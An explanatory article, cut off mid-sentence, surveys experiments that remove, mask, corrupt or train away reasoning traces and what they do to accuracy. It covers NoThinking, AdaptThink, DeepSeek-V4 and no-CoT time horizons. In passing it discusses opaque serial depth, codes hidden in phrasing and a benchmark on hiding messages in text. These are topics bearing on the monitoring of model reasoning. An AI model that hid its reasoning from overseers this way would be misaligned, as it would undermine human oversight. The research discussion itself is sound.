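# Whether a reasoning model needs its visible thinking: what removing, masking and distilling reasoning traces does to accuracy

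## Reasoning traces and the ways of removing them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the format common, and most leading models now use it. The thinking can run to many thousands of words. Users pay for it and wait for it, and developers read it to check what a model is doing, so both have reason to ask whether the answer depends on it. To find out, researchers remove all or part of the thinking, falsify it, or train a model to go without it, and then count how many maths, chemistry or coding problems the model still gets right.

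The reasoning trace, or simply the thinking, is the text a model writes between its thinking markers. The thinking block is the part of the output that holds the trace, and it can be full, empty, cut short or missing. The visible solution comes after the block and contains a worked explanation and the final answer. "Chain of thought" is a wider term for any written intermediate steps, inside or outside the block.

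Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, illustrates a trace with a small problem: find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. Spelled out, the output might look like this:

- Trace: "Try 5 and 5. The sum is 10, but the product is 25. Too big. Try 3 and 7. The sum is 10 and the product is 21. Both conditions hold."
- Visible solution: "We need x + y = 10 and xy = 21. Taking x = 3 gives y = 7, and 3 × 7 = 21."
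- Final answer: "3 and 7."

The multiplication of 3 by 7 appears in both the trace and the visible solution, so the model can still do this working in the solution even after the trace is deleted.

### How a written step enters the computation

A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token it makes one forward pass: the text so far enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer transforms what the layer below passes up, and the top layer yields probabilities for the next token. The model appends the token it picks and starts again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion:

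$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the question, $M$ is one pass through the model, and $\oplus$ means "append". Their analogy is a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word per round, so anything they need to remember has to be written on the board. Real systems store some internal results from earlier passes (the "KV cache") to save time, but recomputing them from the text would give the same values, so the cache holds no information beyond the text.

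Once the model has written "25" in the example above, every later pass can read it instead of multiplying 5 by 5 again. This matters because a single pass has a fixed depth. In a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token. A trace of a thousand tokens can chain a thousand passes together in this way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without passing through readable text. For a transformer with $L$ layers, activations of dimension $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, this depth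 grows as $O(L(\log T + \log D))$. The paper's upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

These are upper limits, and only experiments can show how much a model manages within them without written steps. The limits also depend on the architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly, but that designs which feed internal states from one token's pass straight into the next could raise it a lot. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's Astra reruns some of its layers, though OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Raschka, put the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

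### What researchers take away

Several of the standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly from Anthropic that predates reasoning models. The team prompted a 175-billion-parameter chat model to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks, collected 100 chains of thought per question, and then altered them. Each chain was about four sentences long, which is very short by current standards.

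The early-answering test cuts each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no reasoning, and prompts the model to answer immediately. If that answer matches the one the full chain produced, the remaining sentences did not change it. Cutting changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In the added-mistake test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. When the other model changed "24%" to "20%", the original model used the wrong figure and computed 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the answer options was 6%, and the model picked 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was listed.

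In two further tests, Lanham and colleagues checked whether the chain helps in ways a reader would not notice. Replacing the chain with dots, which gives the model extra positions to compute over but no content, did not improve accuracy. Having another model reword the chain barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues attributed this to the larger model often being able to answer confidently without the chain.

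Reasoning models, with their separate thinking block, opened up more options. The simplest is to fill the block in advance with a dummy. In the "NoThinking" experiment of Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, the block held only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model went on to write a worked solution. A stricter experimenter forbids all written steps and accepts nothing but the answer. The main interventions differ mostly in what they leave behind:

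| Intervention | Same weights? | What it removes | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying the thinking block | Yes | The trace | Steps written in the visible solution |
| Forbidding all written steps | Yes | The trace and the worked explanation | Computation inside its forward passes |
| Cutting the trace short | Yes | Later steps | Steps before the cut |
| Attention masking | Yes | Access to chosen trace tokens | Any text outside the mask |
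| Replacing trace tokens with blanks | Yes | The content of the trace | The extra positions |
| Corrupting a step | Yes | The truth of that step | The rest of the trace, and the chance to spot the error |
| Training on answers without traces | No | Examples of how to write a trace | Whatever habits survive training |
| Loss masking | No | The training signal on chosen tokens | Those tokens, as input |

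The second column matters most when interpreting results. Keeping the same weights tests how an existing model performs when its trace is missing or damaged, whereas training produces a different model, which may have learned a different method.

All the answer-time interventions give the model text it has rarely or never seen, so a fall in accuracy can reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the loss of useful reasoning. On two of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, accuracy fell slightly as the rows of dots grew longer, and they suggested that the unusual input might be the cause.

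### Three things called masking

The word "masking" causes more confusion here than any other, because researchers use it for three procedures that have little in common.

Loss masking happens during training. A model normally learns by raising the probability of every token in the example text, and loss masking multiplies some of those terms by zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

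Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for the rest. Masked tokens remain in the model's context but don't contribute to the loss. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, use this method to preserve a model's ability to produce traces. Ordinary fine-tuning data has answers but no traces, so when a developer formats it for a reasoning model, the thinking block is either empty or absent, and training teaches the model to leave it that way. Masking the loss where the reasoning should have been prevents this. To check whether the model still produces traces after fine-tuning, Twist and colleagues sort its outputs into those with a valid trace, an empty block, no trace at all, or a trace that breaks off.

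Attention masking happens while the model runs. At each layer, the attention mechanism gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights, which set how much each token contributes to the current one. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so it contributes nothing directly to the current token. If the experimenter masks the trace only from the final answer, the result of the reasoning can still reach the answer through the visible solution, which the model wrote while attending to the trace. To block this route, the experimenter has to mask the trace from the whole visible solution as well.

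Token replacement swaps the words of the trace for filler, such as blanks or dots, and leaves everything else in place. If accuracy with filler equals accuracy with the real trace, the trace's content did not improve accuracy. If it equals accuracy with no trace, the extra token positions alone did not help, which is what Lanham and colleagues found.

Only attention masking and token replacement take the trace away from the model. With loss masking, as Twist and colleagues apply it, the model usually still writes one. A report that "masking the reasoning preserved accuracy" could therefore mean either that the model stays accurate without its trace or that it was still using the trace.

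### Routes from question to answer

Most arguments about these experiments depend on a causal diagram with three nodes: the question, the trace and the answer. One path runs from the question through the trace to the answer. Another runs directly from the question to the answer, since the model can read the question again when it answers. In causal inference terms, the trace is a mediator, a variable that carries some of a cause's influence to its effect.

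The total effect of a cause is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change that remains when the variables in between, called mediators, are held fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows that the level at which they are held can determine the result. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its level before treatment, but it does have one if aspirin is held at some higher dose. A reasoning trace is also a mediator, and an empty block, a row of dots and a page of wrong arithmetic are three different settings of it. There is no reason to expect equal accuracy under all three, since wrong arithmetic can mislead a model that would have done well enough with an empty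 block.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning and how much it depends directly on the question, by swapping one or the other for an altered version. For example, one question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version asks about Neptune. When the model gets the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, any loss of accuracy measures the effect of the reasoning. When it gets the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning, the loss measures the direct effect of the question. For GPT-4 on questions of this kind, the effect of the reasoning was 40 points and the direct effect of the question was 22. On school maths, GPT-4 depended more on the question (30 points) than on the reasoning (21), while the older ChatGPT depended almost entirely on the reasoning (56 against 1). These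 models are old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but they make it unlikely that one ratio between the two effects holds for every model and task.

Reasoning models add a fourth node, the visible solution, through which the thinking can affect the answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced DeepSeek-R1's thinking with random reasoning while holding its visible steps fixed. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication went from 99.0% to 98.8%. When they kept the thinking and randomised the visible steps, it fell to 65.2%. The first result measures the direct effect of the thinking given a finished solution, which is easily mistaken for its total effect. R1 wrote the visible steps after reading its thinking, so holding them fixed blocked the main route by which the thinking would affect the answer. Unsurprisingly, a model with the finished working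 in front of it relies little on the earlier thinking. Measuring the total effect would require letting R1 rewrite the solution after its thinking is replaced.

In a single case, a trace is necessary if a given model, with fixed weights, would not have reached the correct answer without it, and sufficient if supplying it would turn a failure into a success. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the standard probabilistic versions. Applied to traces, the probability of necessity is the share of problems solved with the trace that the model would fail without it, and the probability of sufficiency is the share of problems failed without the trace that the model would solve with it. A model can need a whole chain without needing any single sentence in it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines sufficiency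 for a whole chain but necessity for one step within it.

Whether a trace was necessary for an answer is a poor measure of whether it influenced that answer, mainly because the model may have another way to reach it. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a problem but works it out in its trace and copies the result. If the trace is removed, the model falls back on memory and gives the same answer. The trace was therefore not necessary, even though it produced the answer in the original run. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* points out that the probability of necessity does not account for which causal path was active. Corrupting a step can sometimes reveal the active path, because a model that repeats a planted error must have been reading the trace. If the model does not repeat the error, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have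 ignored the trace or may have read it and noticed the mistake.

### Influence is not faithfulness

A faithful trace describes the computation that actually produced the answer. This is a different and stronger property than influencing the answer, as an example from Levy and colleagues shows. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a simple program can compute each from the ones before it. Suppose the program adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Altering one of these numbers would change the later results, but a reader who took them literally would misunderstand what the program is doing.

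A model might also settle on an answer while reading the question and then write an accurate account of how it got there. That account would be faithful, even though deleting it would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues held that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed may be faithful, and that reasoning that shapes the conclusion may not be. They treated each test as a way of ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness.

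Later work has often used "faithfulness" more loosely. Paul and colleagues define it as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer, which describes the steps' influence. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the early-answering and filler tests to single questions. If replacing all the steps after some point with "(...)" leaves the answer unchanged, it counts those steps as unfaithful, though a more cautious reading is that they were unnecessary.

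### One hundred invented problems

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems twice, once with its trace and once with the thinking block emptied, and would get the same result on each problem if it repeated either run.

| | Right without the trace | Wrong without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the trace | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong with the trace | 5 | 15 |

Removing the trace lowers the model's accuracy on these 100 problems from 80% to 60%. Papers usually report this 20-point drop, but the result changed on 30 problems, with 25 losses partly offset by 5 gains. The gains are problems where reasoning led the model away from a correct answer. The trace was necessary for 25 of the 80 problems solved with it, a probability of necessity of 31%. It was sufficient to rescue 25 of the 40 problems failed without it, or 62.5%. For the 55 problems solved both ways, accuracy doesn't show whether the model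 ignored the trace or used it but could also have reached the answer another way.

The cancelling can be nearly complete in practice. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 42% without a chain of thought and 43% with one. Yet cutting the chain short changed the model's answers more on LogiQA than on any other task except the algebra problems.

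Significance tests on accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. Fu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of losses and gains among the problems whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. A split of 15 to 15 would show no sign of an effect, even though the trace would still have decided the result on 30 problems.

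Counting changed results also relies heavily on the assumption that results repeat, but models usually pick tokens partly at random. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently on each run, two runs under identical conditions would disagree on about 32 problems in 100. The count therefore requires either decoding without randomness or several samples per problem, plus a baseline for how often results change on their own.

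Now suppose a developer trains a copy of the model to answer without a trace, and the copy scores 75%. This score measures what a model of that size and design can learn to do without writing out its thinking. The original still drops to 60% when its block is empty, so its trace adds more to its score than the 5 points that separate it from the copy. Training may have taught the copy to carry out more steps inside its forward passes, or to write them in the visible solution. The score also doesn't show which 75 problems the copy solves. They might include all 25 for which the original needed its trace, but the original would still need its trace to solve them.

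## Emptying the thinking block: maths, proofs and code

In their NoThinking experiment, Ma and colleagues filled the thinking block with a dummy sentence. They concluded in April 2025 that current reasoning models do not necessarily need their thinking to perform well. Their accuracy figures are more mixed than that conclusion suggests, and the model they tested still wrote out its working in the visible solution.

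### The NoThinking experiment

The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B on text that R1 generated. The team compared the model's normal output ("Thinking") with its output after the dummy block ("NoThinking"). Their baseline was Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no training in writing long traces.

The two conditions also used different instructions. In the paper's maths example, the instruction in the Thinking prompt is to think carefully and reason step by step, while in the NoThinking prompt it is to give the answer "directly without any thinking process". Some of the measured effect could therefore come from the prompt wording.

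The team used seven benchmarks, four of which contain competition maths: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (an American invitational exam whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999), AMC 2023 (an easier contest in the same series) and the maths part of OlympiadBench. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. MiniF2F and ProofNet require proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

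With no limit on length, NoThinking matched Thinking on MiniF2F and ProofNet while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens, and both methods did much better than the baseline. On the other five benchmarks, NoThinking was less accurate on a single attempt. The gap narrowed with more attempts per problem and had closed by the largest number tested, where NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. Versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on AIME, although with the 7B version NoThinking had not caught up with Thinking after 64 attempts.

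The result on proofs is the paper's strongest evidence that a model can do without its trace, but the model scored low even with the full trace. On a single attempt, it proved 34.8% of the MiniF2F theorems and 5.5% of the ProofNet ones, so its accuracy on ProofNet had almost no room to fall.

Ma and colleagues leave open why the trace made so little difference to proofs. One possible explanation comes from their ProofNet example, a theorem that every element of a finite group has some positive power equal to the identity. The trace contains the textbook argument in ordinary prose and checks of it against a couple of examples, but no Lean. If the hard part for this model is writing Lean that compiles, a trace like that would not help much. This is only one example, and other traces may have been more useful.

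### What catching up at large k means

The multiple-attempt scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ma and colleagues estimate it by generating n answers to each problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct answer. So pass@2 is 50%, while pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 25%.

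When k is large, pass@k can hide a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 60% of the time with its trace and 5% of the time without it. Removing the trace cuts pass@1 from 60% to 5%, a large difference for a user who asks once, but cuts pass@64 only from nearly 100% to 96%. Catching up at k = 64 therefore means only that the model can still find the right answer occasionally.

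On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, the baseline, Qwen-32B-Instruct, also closed the gap as k grew, so results at large k on those two sets hardly distinguish a reasoning model from an ordinary one. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it stayed well behind NoThinking. Training on R1's outputs had apparently improved the reasoning model's short solutions too, and the improvement remained when its thinking block was empty.

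A high pass@k is useful only if the correct answer can be picked out. For Lean proofs, the proof checker does this. For AIME, Ma and colleagues tried majority voting and two methods based on the model's confidence. With up to 3,500 tokens per answer, at least one NoThinking answer was correct on 77.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, but the best selection method picked a correct answer on only 50.0%. The figures for Thinking under the same limit were 73.3% and 46.7%. On OlympiadBench, combining many short NoThinking answers gave 55.8%, slightly above the 54.1% for one full Thinking answer, and the wait was nine times shorter. This is a good argument for running short answers in parallel, but it compares many NoThinking attempts with a single Thinking attempt.

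The gap does not close on every task either. *LiveFMBench* (2026) covers formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Thinking mode improved pass@1, pass@5 and pass@32 for every model compared. The relative gains ranged from 19% to more than 2,000%, though the largest are only possible from a score close to zero.

### Comparing at an equal number of tokens

Since NoThinking uses far fewer tokens, Ma and colleagues also compared the two conditions at roughly equal length. They used budget forcing, a technique adapted from Muennighoff and colleagues. When the output reached a set limit, they closed the thinking block if it was still open and appended "Final Answer:" so that the model had to answer at once. For programming problems, they instead appended the marker that opens a code block.

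NoThinking usually did better under these limits. On AMC 2023, with about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% against 28.9% for Thinking. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, it was ahead at every k on the maths benchmarks. At around 3,500 tokens, Thinking was more accurate on a single attempt, but NoThinking was ahead from k = 2 onwards.

The team set the token limits by running NoThinking first, recording its average length, and giving Thinking slightly less than that. Most NoThinking answers could therefore finish, while many Thinking traces were cut off partway. When a trace was cut off, the model also had no room to write out a solution, because it was forced straight to "Final Answer:". The 22-point difference on AMC 2023 is therefore between complete short solutions and the openings of long explorations cut off at 700 tokens. This result is useful to a developer with a fixed token budget, but it is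 weak evidence about whether an uninterrupted trace improves the answer.

LiveCodeBench was the exception, as thinking did better there on single attempts even under tight token limits. Ma and colleagues attribute this to emptying the block having saved relatively few tokens. The model may have moved much of its working into the visible solution.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They told each model to reason only in code, only in natural-language comments, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. They measured how many tokens each model used in each condition, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

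With no limit on length, three of the models scored only 3–10% without reasoning on problems from HMMT, a student contest run by Harvard and MIT, while Gemini still scored 50%. When length was limited, models sometimes did better without reasoning than with a shortened chain of thought. On AIME, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a chain of thought cut to half its usual length and 53% with no reasoning. Gemini scored 17% with a tenth of its usual chain of thought and 67% with none. Grok's accuracy fell little, and it still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual chain of thought.

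Su and colleagues infer that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models. That may be true, but they describe no step that forces an answer when the tokens run out, so they can't rule out that models still reasoning at the limit simply never gave one. The limits are also shares of each condition's own length, so "50%" stands for very different numbers of tokens with and without a chain of thought.

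The no-reasoning scores are also odd. An AIME answer has at most three digits, so a tenth of the length of a bare answer would be about one token. Gemini still got two thirds of the problems right under that limit. Either the no-reasoning outputs contained much more than an answer, or the limit didn't apply to them as described.

The same caution applies to Su and colleagues' finding that shortening the reasoning harms accuracy less when it is written as code than as prose. With reasoning limited to half its usual length, Gemini scored 47% with code and 0% with comments. They suggest that half a loop still conveys what the programmer intended. However, they got the answers by running the code, and a program that stops in the middle rarely runs. The correct answers probably came from programs that fitted within the limit.

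### The working that remains

What NoThinking takes away is easiest to see in one of the paper's AIME problems. Two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, satisfy

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10,$$

and the task is to find xy. With thinking, the model used 6,099 tokens. It reached xy = 25 fairly early in the trace and then doubted that the problem could be so simple. It tried x = y = 5, found that this failed, and went through a long numerical search by hand before confirming 25 with a neater argument.

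With the block emptied, the model used 373 tokens. In its visible solution, it rewrote the two equations as log_x(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y), noted that these logarithms are reciprocals, and got 10/x = 2y/5, so xy = 25. This derivation is a complete chain of thought, without the false starts and checking that NoThinking removed.

The paper's LiveCodeBench example is similar. The problem gives three cards in some order and asks whether one swap can turn them into "abc". With its thinking block emptied, the model wrote a program that counts the letters out of place and answers yes if the count is zero or two. With thinking, the model considered the same rule in its trace but wrongly counted all three letters of "cba" as out of place, so it dropped the rule and wrote a program that tries every swap. Both programs are correct, but the first is more elegant.

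So Ma and colleagues compare long reasoning plus a worked solution with a worked solution alone. Researchers had studied how much the worked solution contributes before reasoning models were common. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. Written steps improved results by an average of 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

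Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, on 14 models and 20 datasets, followed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also split the mathematical and logical problems into planning (such as turning the question into equations) and execution (working through them), and found that the steps helped mainly with execution.

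Those models had no separate thinking block, so the results do not transfer directly. But they help explain why NoThinking does as well as it does. Short written steps help most in maths, and NoThinking keeps them.

### Harder problems

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, ran a cleaner comparison. They left the block empty, without a dummy sentence, and allowed 16,000 tokens in both conditions, so a tight budget did not put the thinking condition at a disadvantage. They drew 16 answers with thinking and 16 without from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5.

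Accuracy was about the same in both conditions on Levels 1 to 3, and slightly higher without thinking on Level 1. Even at Level 4, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. The clear benefit came on the hardest ones. Results on whole benchmarks, for the 7B model and a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters, show the same trend in maths:

| Benchmark | 7B, thinking | 7B, empty block | 1.5B, thinking | 1.5B, empty block |
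|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 87.9% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 90.2% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 29.4% | 14.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 63.4% | 51.2% | 35.7% | 20.6% |

With the thinking block emptied, the 7B model's accuracy fell by 3% on GSM8K, 11% on MATH500 and 55% on AIME, relative to its accuracy with thinking. These are net losses, so the trace may have decided the result on more problems than the figures show. The visible solutions were longer on harder problems, rising from 283 tokens on GSM8K to 1,929 on AIME, but the extra length was not enough to make up for the missing trace.

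MMLU does not fit the trend, because the models lost more accuracy on it than on GSM8K even though its questions mostly need less calculation. The smaller model scored 20.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The model may have answered in a form the scoring did not recognise, or the empty block may have disrupted it in some other way.

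Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models to produce a thinking trace on some problems and skip it on others. They rewarded correct responses and gave a small bonus for leaving the block empty, so skipping the trace increased the expected reward only where it reduced accuracy very little. The trained 7B model skipped its trace on 99.6% of GSM8K problems, 76.6% of MATH500 and 6.3% of AIME 2024. Even with the bonus set to zero, the 1.5B model learned to skip the trace on 70% of GSM8K and half of MATH500, but on only 0.2% of AIME.

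This is good evidence that on easy problems the trace adds nothing to a model trained to work without it. It doesn't show the same for the original model, because training clearly improved the model's short solutions. On GSM8K, the trained 7B model scored 91.0% with its thinking block nearly always empty, while the original scored 87.9% with thinking.

### Thinking on and off in current models

Many newer models come with a switch, and their developers train them for both settings. An empty block is then familiar input, which removes one of the main objections to the NoThinking design. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for the V4-Pro model with thinking off and at two levels of effort:

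| Benchmark | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (maths) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Apex Shortlist (very hard maths) | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SWE Verified (fixing real software) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
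| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

With thinking off, the model loses well over half its score on contest maths, even though the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A 2026 model that writes out a solution without a thinking trace solves about a third of the HMMT problems. Small models can lose nearly all of their score. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that Metis-1.6 Logos, a small model, scored 67.5% on AIME 2026 in its thinking mode and 6.7% in its direct mode. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 24.6% to 13.7%.

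The DeepSeek comparison has its own budget problem. The context window for maths and knowledge questions was 8,000 tokens with thinking off, 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max, so some solutions written with thinking off may have run out of room. With thinking off, the smaller V4-Flash also beat V4-Pro on HMMT, 40.8 to 31.7, although the two are almost level at Max. Flash may write more working in its visible solutions, in which case the score with thinking off partly measures how much working a model shows.

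*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily as the effort setting goes up. This fits the idea that longer traces help, but the setting may also change things other than length.

Without thinking, V4-Pro lost 37 points on self-contained programming problems but only 7 on SWE Verified. A likely reason is that in SWE Verified tasks the model can run commands, edit files and read the results for up to 500 steps. Much of its intermediate work is in those commands and test outputs, which remain when thinking is turned off.

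Outside maths and code, the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found seems to hold for reasoning models too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with thinking on and off on the American law-school admission test. Over 1,037 practice questions, thinking added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension.

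That study also compared results question by question, which most comparisons don't do. On a separate, small test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got four questions right only with thinking, and Opus 4 got six. Neither model missed a question with thinking that it had answered correctly without it.

A model that remembers an answer from training will do well with an empty thinking block, which can make thinking look less useful than it is. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that Anthropic's Sonnet model, at low effort, correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions on the 2026 exam, which took place after the model's training data ended, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. These are different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ma and colleagues guarded against memorisation by including AIME 2025, which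 was new at the time, and their results held on it.

### Reasoning that moves into the visible solution

A model can still reason in its visible answer when its thinking block is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. With thinking on, the model scored 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens. In one example, the thinking block is empty but the visible solution contains "wait", a self-interruption typical of reasoning traces. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also found that models with a thinking switch write longer answers and use more reflective phrases in no-think mode than ordinary instruction-tuned models do.

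How much reasoning moves from the thinking block into the answer probably depends on how the model was trained. Zhu and Li (2025) report in their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, that models trained by reinforcement learning often keep reasoning when told to go straight to the answer, while models trained on another model's outputs usually comply. Ma and colleagues used a model of the second kind. In the AdaptThink experiments, which started from the same family, Zhang and colleagues searched the no-thinking solutions for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words appeared in 0.9% of the original 7B model's solutions and 4.2% after training, and average length rose from 341 to 426 tokens. Little reasoning moved into the solutions, but the count covered only problems where the trained model chose to skip its thinking, and these were mostly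 easy.

Other training methods leak far more thinking into the answer. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) notes that a method by Tu and colleagues, which did not cap the length of no-think answers, produced no-think answers nearly as long as the thinking ones. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports interventions on the weights, activations and attention heads of models trained by reinforcement learning in no-think mode, and attributes a large part of their improvement to this leakage. A rising no-think score may therefore mean the model has started to reason in the visible solution, where the no-think switch has no effect.

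The most systematic measurements come from Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*. They turned thinking off, or down to the minimum, in six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They then had another model judge whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference, such as a calculation or a deduction. Five human annotators agreed with the judge on 98.8% of labels on average. The judge found such a step in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions, and 99.7% of responses to GSM8K and MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

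The form of a question can affect both accuracy and how often a model reasons in its response, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice maths questions for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. When the model had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 37% of its responses contained visible reasoning and it was right 79% of the time. When it had to find the answer without options, 90% of its responses contained visible reasoning and it was right 53% of the time.

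On open-ended maths, a model with "thinking off" almost always still reasons in its written answer. When Lei and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, 62% of the open-ended responses still contained inference, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When they forced four of the models to begin with the answer, accuracy on those tasks dropped from 83.8% to 32.8%.

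## Answering with no written steps at all

A model whose thinking block is emptied, as in the NoThinking experiment, can still work through the problem in its visible solution. A stricter test forbids all written steps, so the reply has to begin with the answer. Anything the model gets right must then come from memory or computation inside its forward passes.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test of this kind, published in June 2026 as the report *Think Fast*. "No-CoT" means "no chain of thought". The researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and fixed output formats stopped the models from writing any reasoning before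 the answer. The headline results come from questions with very short answers, because a model that has to write a program can reason in the comments.

### From accuracy to minutes

Average accuracy over 43 benchmarks depends heavily on how hard the chosen questions happen to be. Ward and colleagues therefore report a "time horizon", a measure that the evaluation group METR had used for software tasks. It is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. To estimate it, they fit a curve to each model's success rate:

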